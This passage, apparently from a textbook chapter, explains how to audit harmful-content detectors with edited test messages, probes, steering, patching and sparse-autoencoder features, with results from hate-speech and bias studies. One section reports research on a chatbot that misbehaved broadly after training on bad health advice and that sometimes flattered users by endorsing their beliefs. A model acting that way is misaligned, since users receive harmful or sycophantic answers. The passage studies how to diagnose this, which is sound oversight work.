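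The auditor can estimate the 5% figure instead of guessing it, by running the test on 20 control models, such as keyword models and copies trained on scrambled text, and counting how many pass. If none do, the formula for comparing a model with randomised copies gives 1/21, or just under 5%. But this estimate covers only the kinds of shortcut that the controls represent. If 40% of detectors with some subtler shortcut would pass, the ratio is only 2, and a pass raises the probability from 51% to 68%. The 50 messages in a cell, like repeated maps of one detector, aren't independent, so the whole test counts as one piece of evidence.

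A chatbot's answers can vary by chance, so a single changed answer proves little. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) therefore sample 30 responses to each version of a prompt. They count an edit as effective if it changes how often a behaviour occurs by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if the change is at most 15. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range for a short program that picks a random number. It did so in 26 of 30 responses when the program's two inputs were named "max" and "min", and in 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". The arithmetic was the same in both versions, so the familiar names had caused the errors.

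In their study, another AI system generates such edits and runs them, for about one or two dollars per investigation. They also gave that kind of system three tools that read a model's internal activations and had it predict which edits would matter. With none of the tools did it predict better than it did from reading the conversation alone. An auditor who can edit the text has little reason to rely on a prediction of the edit's effect.

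### What current models get right and wrong

The test should detect a keyword dependence when there is one, and *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) checks this directly. The researchers trained models on responses to 256 harmful requests. In each version, they added an explicit refusal only where the request contained one chosen word, such as "kill" or "steal". They then asked 50 harmless questions containing each word. The models complied less often when a question contained the word chosen for their training, while their behaviour on the other questions hardly changed. The cell for alarming words without danger had therefore revealed a shortcut that the training was known to have created.

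Ready-made prompt sets exist for this cell. XSTest, for example, has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe requests and 200 unsafe ones. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) uses it to measure refusals and scores harm separately, because a chatbot that doesn't refuse a request has not necessarily carried it out. The two scores are worth keeping separate in any test that treats a refusal as a sign that the model has recognised danger.

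The most detailed recent audit, *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026), tested four current models from Chinese companies on HateCheck, a public set of 3,728 short texts that includes threats, negated hate and quotations of hate by people who object to it. All four scored at least 95% in balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on hateful texts and its accuracy on harmless ones. A keyword model would be unlikely to score that high, because many of the harmless texts contain hateful words.

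But despite the high average, some models did worse on statements about women. HateCheck has 421 sentence templates, each filled in for seven groups, so the versions differ only in the group named. One model, Hy4 Preview, missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about the other groups. For DeepSeek Flash the gap was 4.4 points. A third model, GLM-5.3-Flash, labelled "I really am just going to murder that trans person" as hateful. When the sentence said "that woman", the model called it an exaggerated expression of frustration.

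The model was not applying a single definition of hate speech. A reasonable definition might exclude a threat against one woman, but it would then also exclude a threat against the trans person. Wang and Song added HateCheck's own definition to the prompt, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, and the gaps for women shrank too little to rule out chance. Hy4 did follow the definition in another respect, becoming worse at recognising hatred of immigrants, whom the definition doesn't mention.

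A model can fail on some texts in such a set without lacking the concept. All four models made the same mistake on 26 texts, about ten times as many as expected by chance. Twenty-four of these were insults or threats against individuals or against groups that HateCheck doesn't count as protected, such as "You are human garbage." The benchmark labels them as not hateful, and the models evidently use a broader definition of hate speech. An auditor has to decide which definition matters before counting these as errors. MiniMax M3.1 Flash also failed in a different way, flagging 27 of 173 texts that quote hate speech to oppose it. It gave the quoted words as its reason for flagging the texts, even while noting that they were quoted, though a model's stated reasons may not reflect how it reached its answer.

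Wang and Song also tested whether it helps to score pairs, giving a model credit only if it answers both the original and the edited text correctly. They used film reviews that people had edited slightly to reverse the opinion. DeepSeek was right on 95.5% of the originals and 92.0% of the edited versions, and it got both right in 87.7% of pairs. If its errors were independent, we would expect 87.9%, so the pair score added almost nothing. It had little room to add more, because with accuracies this high it has to lie between 87.5% and 92.0%. Reporting accuracy separately for the originals and the edited versions is simpler and loses little.

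Language models still often handle negation poorly. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and then on the same questions with a "not" added. When a model had answered the original question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated version in 37% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in about 40% of cases and GPT-5.6 Luna in 52%. The models repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident of it.

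These questions are odd, and a person asked to name what is not the capital of Spain might suspect a typo. "I will not hurt you" is an ordinary sentence, so the failure rates for threats may be much lower. But the result shows that a model can perform well in general and still fail on negation, so negation needs its own test. It also gives a reason to use threats that the model recognises with high confidence, because it may be most likely to overlook a "not" in those.

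### What a pass leaves open

A pass covers only the range of texts in the test. *SEAHateCheck* (2026), a version of HateCheck for Southeast Asian languages, gives an idea of how much that matters. The accuracy of the twelve models it tested on direct threats in Tagalog ranged from 59% to 100%. SeaLLM, which scored 100%, also did very well on other kinds of hateful text, but a model that flagged everything would score 100% on all of them. Only SeaLLM's results on harmless texts could show whether it was distinguishing them from hateful ones.

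Another weakness of public tests such as HateCheck, which appeared in 2021, is that a model may have been trained on their sentences or on imitations of them. An auditor who wants to test how a detector responds to new wording should write new messages and keep them private.

Even with new messages, a detector may rely on a cue that the writers didn't notice. Threats without violent words often mention the reader's home, work or family, because the sender wants to show how much they know. A detector that flags any mention of the reader's relatives would catch "I know which school your daughter goes to" and do well in the cell that was supposed to be hardest. To expose its reliance on this cue, the auditor needs harmless messages that also mention relatives, such as "Your daughter left her coat at school."

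The attribution map can help the auditor choose which words to test. If "daughter" has the highest score in many of the threats that the detector catches, the auditor can put that word into the next set of harmless messages. The detector's output on those messages will show whether it was using the word as a shortcut.

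## Looking for the concept inside the model

Putting "daughter" into a harmless message shows whether the detector reacts to the word, but not how it uses the word. Anyone with a copy of the model can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes between the text and the score. Researchers can read these numbers and change them while the model runs to see what happens to the output.

### What a score per word leaves out

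Very different computations can produce the same attribution map. A detector whose map gives "kill" the highest score may only react to violent verbs, or it may represent the verb, who is acting and who is acted on as separate numbers that a later layer combines.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, illustrate the problem with a syllogism: Socrates is human, all humans are mortal, therefore Socrates is mortal. A high score for "Socrates" could mean that the model responded to the word itself, to the fact that it is a name, to its place in the argument or to its capital letter. They think image patches are less ambiguous because a patch showing a dog's ear, for example, has few possible interpretations, and these are closely related.

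Evidence from inside the model can support two claims that an attribution map can't. The first is that the activations encode whether a message is a threat. The second is that the output depends on this information. The second claim needs separate evidence.

### Reading a property with a probe

To test whether a detector encodes threats, a researcher runs it on a few thousand labelled messages, saves the activations h from one layer, and trains a probe on them. The simplest kind is linear:

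probability of a threat = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Training adjusts only the probe's numbers, w and b, and leaves the detector unchanged. If the probe then classifies new messages well, the activations contained the information.

The trouble is that the probe learns too. A flexible probe with enough examples can memorise which words go with which label, and its accuracy then reflects its own training more than the model's. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure this. Their probes read parts of speech, such as noun or past-tense verb, from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn this control task only by recognising each word and remembering its arbitrary tag. They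 call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| The same network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes look equally good on the real task, but the large network learned random tags almost as well. Selectivity can also change a conclusion about the model. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer merely makes it easier to identify words.

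*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, still presents selectivity as the standard check on probes, although researchers have criticised that check for years. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, whereas the control task gives it the same random tag every time, so the best solution is pure memorisation and doesn't resemble language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one kind of probe got 74% of the random tags right, which made it look unselective, although the paper's other tests had shown the opposite. The paper's explanation is that activations encode each word's identity, so success on the control task isn't due to the probe alone.

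A more basic problem for a threat probe is that high selectivity doesn't rule out reliance on violent words. It shows that the probe has little capacity to memorise arbitrary lists, but violent words are not an arbitrary list, and a language model may well represent them similarly. A linear probe could use that similarity to achieve high accuracy and selectivity while still classifying "My knees are killing me" as a threat. The control therefore has to test specifically whether the probe relies on violent words.

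*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) has a control of this kind. Its probes predict whether transplanting an internal state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled the success labels among states at the same position and trained new probes on them. On a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1, the original probes beat these controls by an average of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B. The equivalent for threats is to shuffle the labels among messages that contain the same violent word, so that a probe that detects only the word cannot beat the control.

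### Changing the activations

A probe finds a correlation, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out. Finding out whether the output depends on the property takes an intervention. If a direction v, scaled to length 1, stands for the property, a researcher can remove it from the activations or add more of it:

removal: h′ = h − (h · v)v

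addition: h′ = h + αv

Adding a direction to change a model's behaviour is called steering. Removing a direction means subtracting the activation's component along it. Suppose the activation h is (3, 1) and the direction v is (0.6, 0.8). Then h · v is 2.6, and removal leaves (1.44, −1.08). If a detector's threat logit is 2h₁ + h₂, removal lowers it from 7 to 1.8. If the logit is 4h₁ − 3h₂, it stays at 9. Only the first detector uses v, although a probe could read v from the activations equally well in both cases.

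Another option, called patching, is to copy an activation from a different text. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of running a model on "the capital of France is" while replacing one activation with its value for "the capital of Italy is". If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, that activation carries information about the country. The test can't detect anything the two prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city. An auditor can therefore rule out vocabulary by choosing prompts that contain the same words, such as "My brother will hurt you" and "You will hurt my brother". Any activation that changes the threat score when copied from one to the other carries something about who is hurting whom.

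### Naming a unit after its favourite texts

These interventions require a direction to change. Researchers often find one by starting with a unit inside the model, such as a single neuron, and collecting the texts that activate it most. If those texts are full of words like "hurt" and "kill", they call it the threat neuron. This repeats the inference from the attribution map, with the words linked to a neuron instead of an output. The neuron may respond only to violent verbs.

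Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how misleading such names can be. They ran BERT on 624,712 sentences from the question site Quora, two collections of Wikipedia text and a collection of online novels. The Quora sentences that activated neuron 221 most were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from one of the Wikipedia collections reported historical events and began with a date, and those from the novels described people taking out objects. Each source alone would have suggested a clear but different name for the neuron.

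To see how general this was, annotators read sets of ten sentences and noted any pattern. They did not know whether a set contained top-activating sentences or random ones. Some of the top-activating sets came from single neurons and others from random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons:

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Both annotators saw a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
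|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron (25 sets) | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Top sentences for a random direction (33 sets) | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| At random (29 sets) | 14% | 38% | 48% |

A random direction gave a clear pattern as often as a neuron did, so a clear pattern is not evidence that the unit has a special role in the model. The last row shows that in 15 of the 29 random sets, at least one person saw a pattern even though nobody had put one there. Across the four sources, each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns.

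This happens partly because BERT gives similar sentences similar activations. The sentence furthest along a direction tends to have similar sentences close behind it, and together they look like a theme. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the activation space, so the theme changes with the dataset. Some patterns were real, however. For 1.9% of the pairs of a neuron and a common word, the word became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose in all four datasets, a far higher share than chance would produce. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing any name for a neuron or direction on several datasets.

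### Features with better names and the same problem

Researchers now usually name features instead of neurons, since one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. They find features with a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of directions:

activation ≈ b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + …

Each v is the direction of one feature, and each f is the strength of that feature in the current text. Training forces most of the strengths to zero, in the hope that each feature will stand for one thing. There can be thousands or millions of features, so a language model normally reads the texts that activate each feature most and then names it. A common way to check a name is to test whether a language model can use it to predict where the feature is active.

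In January 2025, Heap and colleagues ran this procedure on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. In the largest model, the names of features from the random copies passed the check about as well as those from the trained model. In the smallest, names from the random copies did worse. The check was working, because scores stayed near chance in a control where a word got new random numbers each time it occurred.

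Even a random network passes on which words are in a text, so one of its features can respond to "hurt" and be easy to name. The random copies' features tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth, while the trained model's features responded to more tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude that a name that scores well is poor evidence that the model has learned anything, but not that the features of trained models are meaningless.

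Feature names can also be wrong in trained models. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports that a feature labelled as third-person singular verbs responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. Sentences written to fit the original label did not activate it. *MetaSAEs* (2026) describes one feature that covered both baked cookies and browser cookies until a different training method separated them.

Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, measured how much of this mixing comes from the words themselves. They compared models' activations for pairs of sentences, using 407 words with more than one sense, such as "bank". In all nine models, with up to 70 billion parameters, sentences that shared a word but not its meaning had more similar activations than sentences that shared a meaning but not the word. This gap shrank in later layers, so those are a better place to look for a concept.

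Sparse autoencoders did not remove the effect. Depending on the model and layer, 18% to 36% of the features active for these words responded about equally to both senses. One GPT-2 feature, labeled "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale", didn't distinguish the senses of 232 different words, including "foot", "church" and "kick". Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that this feature encodes word form. It is safer to conclude that the label is wrong, because the feature was active on 47.5% of all inputs and so can hardly identify a word.

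Researchers can test the names of features with the same kind of editing they use to test a detector. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested features that were much more active on step-by-step reasoning than on ordinary web text. For each feature, they inserted a few of the tokens that activate it most strongly into the ordinary text. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, between 45% and 90% of the features became more active, counting small effects. In the 14 main combinations, 23% to 66% of the features showed a large effect.

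For 248 features that passed, Ma and colleagues had the language model Gemini 3 Pro look for counterexamples, both text without reasoning that activated the feature and paraphrased reasoning that didn't. Gemini judged that none of the 248 was a genuine reasoning feature. This standard is strict, because a feature that activates correctly on most texts can still fail when a capable model gets ten rounds to find exceptions. Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that reasoning may be spread over many features, so that no single one could pass. But researchers who label a feature "threat" based on its top texts have not run even the easier test.

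### Separating profession from gender

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. The training data contained only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could get every training example right by learning either profession or gender. The test data had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses, so gender no longer predicted profession. On that data, a classifier that followed only profession would match the person's gender 50% of the time.

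They built the classifiers on two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and then proceeded in four steps:

1. Apply integrated gradients to the internal features instead of the words, to estimate how much the classifier's performance would change if each feature were zero. This picked out 67 features in Pythia and 46 in Gemma.
2. Have a person inspect each feature's top texts and the words it makes more likely, and decide whether it has to do with profession. The person rejected 55 of the Pythia features and 43 of the Gemma features, including some that promote language associated with women.
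3. Set the rejected features to zero.
4. Retrain only the final layer, on the same one-sided data as before.

The table gives accuracy on the balanced test data, in per cent. "Worst group" is the accuracy on profession for whichever of the four groups did worst:

| Classifier | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
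| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| Random features removed | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| Rejected features removed | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| Rejected features removed, final layer retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

The original classifiers had mostly learned gender. Removing the rejected features nearly eliminated their reliance on it, and after retraining, both classifiers did about as well as ones trained on balanced data. Removing the same number of random features changed almost nothing. Removing individual neurons worked less well than removing the rejected features. Even when the researchers used the balanced labels to find the 55 Pythia neurons most responsible for the gender bias, removing them left gender accuracy at 73.2%, because the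 same neurons also helped to identify professions.

The person in the second step relied partly on top texts, the same kind of evidence that misled people about neuron 221. But the balanced test provided a check on the feature names. If they had been badly wrong, removing the features would not have shifted the classifier from gender to profession. This confirms the names as a group, though some of the 55 features may be mislabelled.

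It doesn't show that what remained is the concept of a profession. The data crossed profession only with gender, so a classifier that relied on "hospital" and "university" might do just as well. It is also possible to get such a result without using features. A competing method, which based the classifier only on how closely a biography matched a list of chosen concepts, reached 90.2% on profession with Gemma and 86.7% for the worst group. This was better than removing features without retraining, but not better than removing them and retraining.

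In a follow-up, *Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation*, Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) removed unwanted features during training instead of afterwards. This eliminated the gender cue. On a second task, where a model had to learn which multiple-choice questions to answer and which to ignore, the method worked in 10 of 16 scenarios.

### Attribution as a way to choose what to test

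In the profession experiment, attribution produced a list of suspects, and the intervention tested them. OpenAI researchers use the same division of labour on chatbots. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, studied a model that had been through training on inaccurate health information and had begun to misbehave on other subjects too. They collected 35 pairs of answers, one acceptable and one not, each pair written by the model in reply to the same prompt. For each internal feature and each token of the prompt, they calculated

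estimated effect = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here d is the feature's direction, a is the activation, ā is its average over many prompts, and g is the gradient of the loss, which is higher when the model gives the answer a lower probability. If g · d is −0.2 and the activation lies 3 above average along d, the estimate is 0.6, meaning that setting the feature to its average would raise the loss by about 0.6 and make the answer less likely. Subtracting the estimate for the acceptable answer from the estimate for the bad one gives an estimate of how much the feature favoured the bad answer over the acceptable one.

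This method applies gradient times input to features inside the model, with a baseline added. It makes the search practical, because OpenAI's dictionaries typically have two million features and testing each one separately would take two million runs. Like gradient times input, it misjudges a feature wherever the output has levelled off.

The researchers tested the 100 features with the highest estimates by steering. They suppressed each feature in the misbehaving model, added it to a well-behaved one, and had GPT-5 grade the new answers. Compared with 100 features chosen because their activity differed most between the two models, more of these features changed the behaviour, and the average change was larger. The researchers then repeated the process with 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have. The same feature came first in both searches. Adding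 it increased general misbehaviour by 53% and unwanted endorsement by 40%, more than any other feature they tested.

Different evidence suggested different names for this feature. GPT-5 described its top texts as long political argument. The words it promotes include "outrage" and "screaming", and answers steered with it were aggressive and inflammatory. Dupre la Tour and Mossing named it "provocative". Someone who saw only the top texts would probably have called it a politics feature and struggled to connect it to bad health advice.

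### What an intervention leaves unsettled

Steering shows what a feature can do when someone amplifies it, possibly far beyond any level the model reaches by itself. Ma and colleagues added three supposed reasoning features to Gemma-3-12B at twice their highest recorded strength. Accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3% for the three features. The features may matter for reasoning, or any change of that size may disrupt the model. Ma and colleagues consider steering an unreliable guide to what a feature encodes.

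Removing neurons also has side effects, so the results need to be compared with those from removing random neurons. Ait Hou and Hwa removed neurons in GPT-2 that responded to one sense of a word and measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. For one group of senses, perplexity rose by 0.55 on sentences with the targeted sense and barely changed on the others. But removing the same number of random neurons lowered perplexity on the same sentences by 0.64, so the 0.55 rise may reflect general disturbance to the model. For the other group of senses, perplexity rose by 2.62, which is much harder to explain that way.

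If removing a feature changes nothing, the model may still use the concept, because another feature may have the same effect. Zhang and Wang found such a pair in Pythia-160M. One feature responds to "the" and was active 316 times. The other responds to words like "whose" and was active 57 times. They were active together only 7 times, yet adding either one made the same next word more likely, by about the same amount. A detector might likewise have one threat feature for polite messages and another for rude ones, and removing the first would not change its output on rude messages.

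Further training can also bring back a concept that researchers removed. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, trained DistilBERT to recognise names and then deleted the half of its neurons that responded most to place names. Its F1 score, which combines missed names and false alarms, fell from 0.937 to 0.034. Two more passes through the training data raised it to 0.915, and other neurons, many in earlier layers, had taken over the role of the deleted ones.

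The collapse is weaker evidence than it looks, because deleting half of a model's neurons would damage almost any ability. In a second model, DistilGPT2, deleting random neurons did more harm than deleting the place-name neurons. The recovery doesn't prove that the model had a hidden copy of the concept, because the model could have relearned it from the training examples. Still, anyone who removes a feature from a detector should repeat the test after updating the detector.

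The remaining uncertainty is about scope. According to *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), a sparse autoencoder may split a family of related things among several features and learn none that responds to the whole family. So a detector may have no single "threat" feature even if it has learned the concept. To find out what a feature covers, an auditor can run it through the four kinds of message from the behavioural test, recording how active it is and how far the threat logit falls without it. These are invented results for three features:

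| Message | Feature A: activity, fall in logit | Feature B: activity, fall in logit | Feature C: activity, fall in logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| I will kill you. | 9, 2.1 | 8, 2.4 | 8, 2.2 |
| My knees are killing me. | 8, 1.9 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| I know which school your daughter goes to. | 0, 0 | 6, 1.8 | 0, 0 |
| See you on Friday. | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

A threat detector might have three features. Feature A responds to violent words, B responds to threats however they are worded, and C responds only to threats made in violent words. "I will kill you" could be the text that activates each of them most strongly, and removing any one would lower the detector's score for that text. An auditor who found only C might conclude that the detector misses veiled threats, even though another feature detects them.
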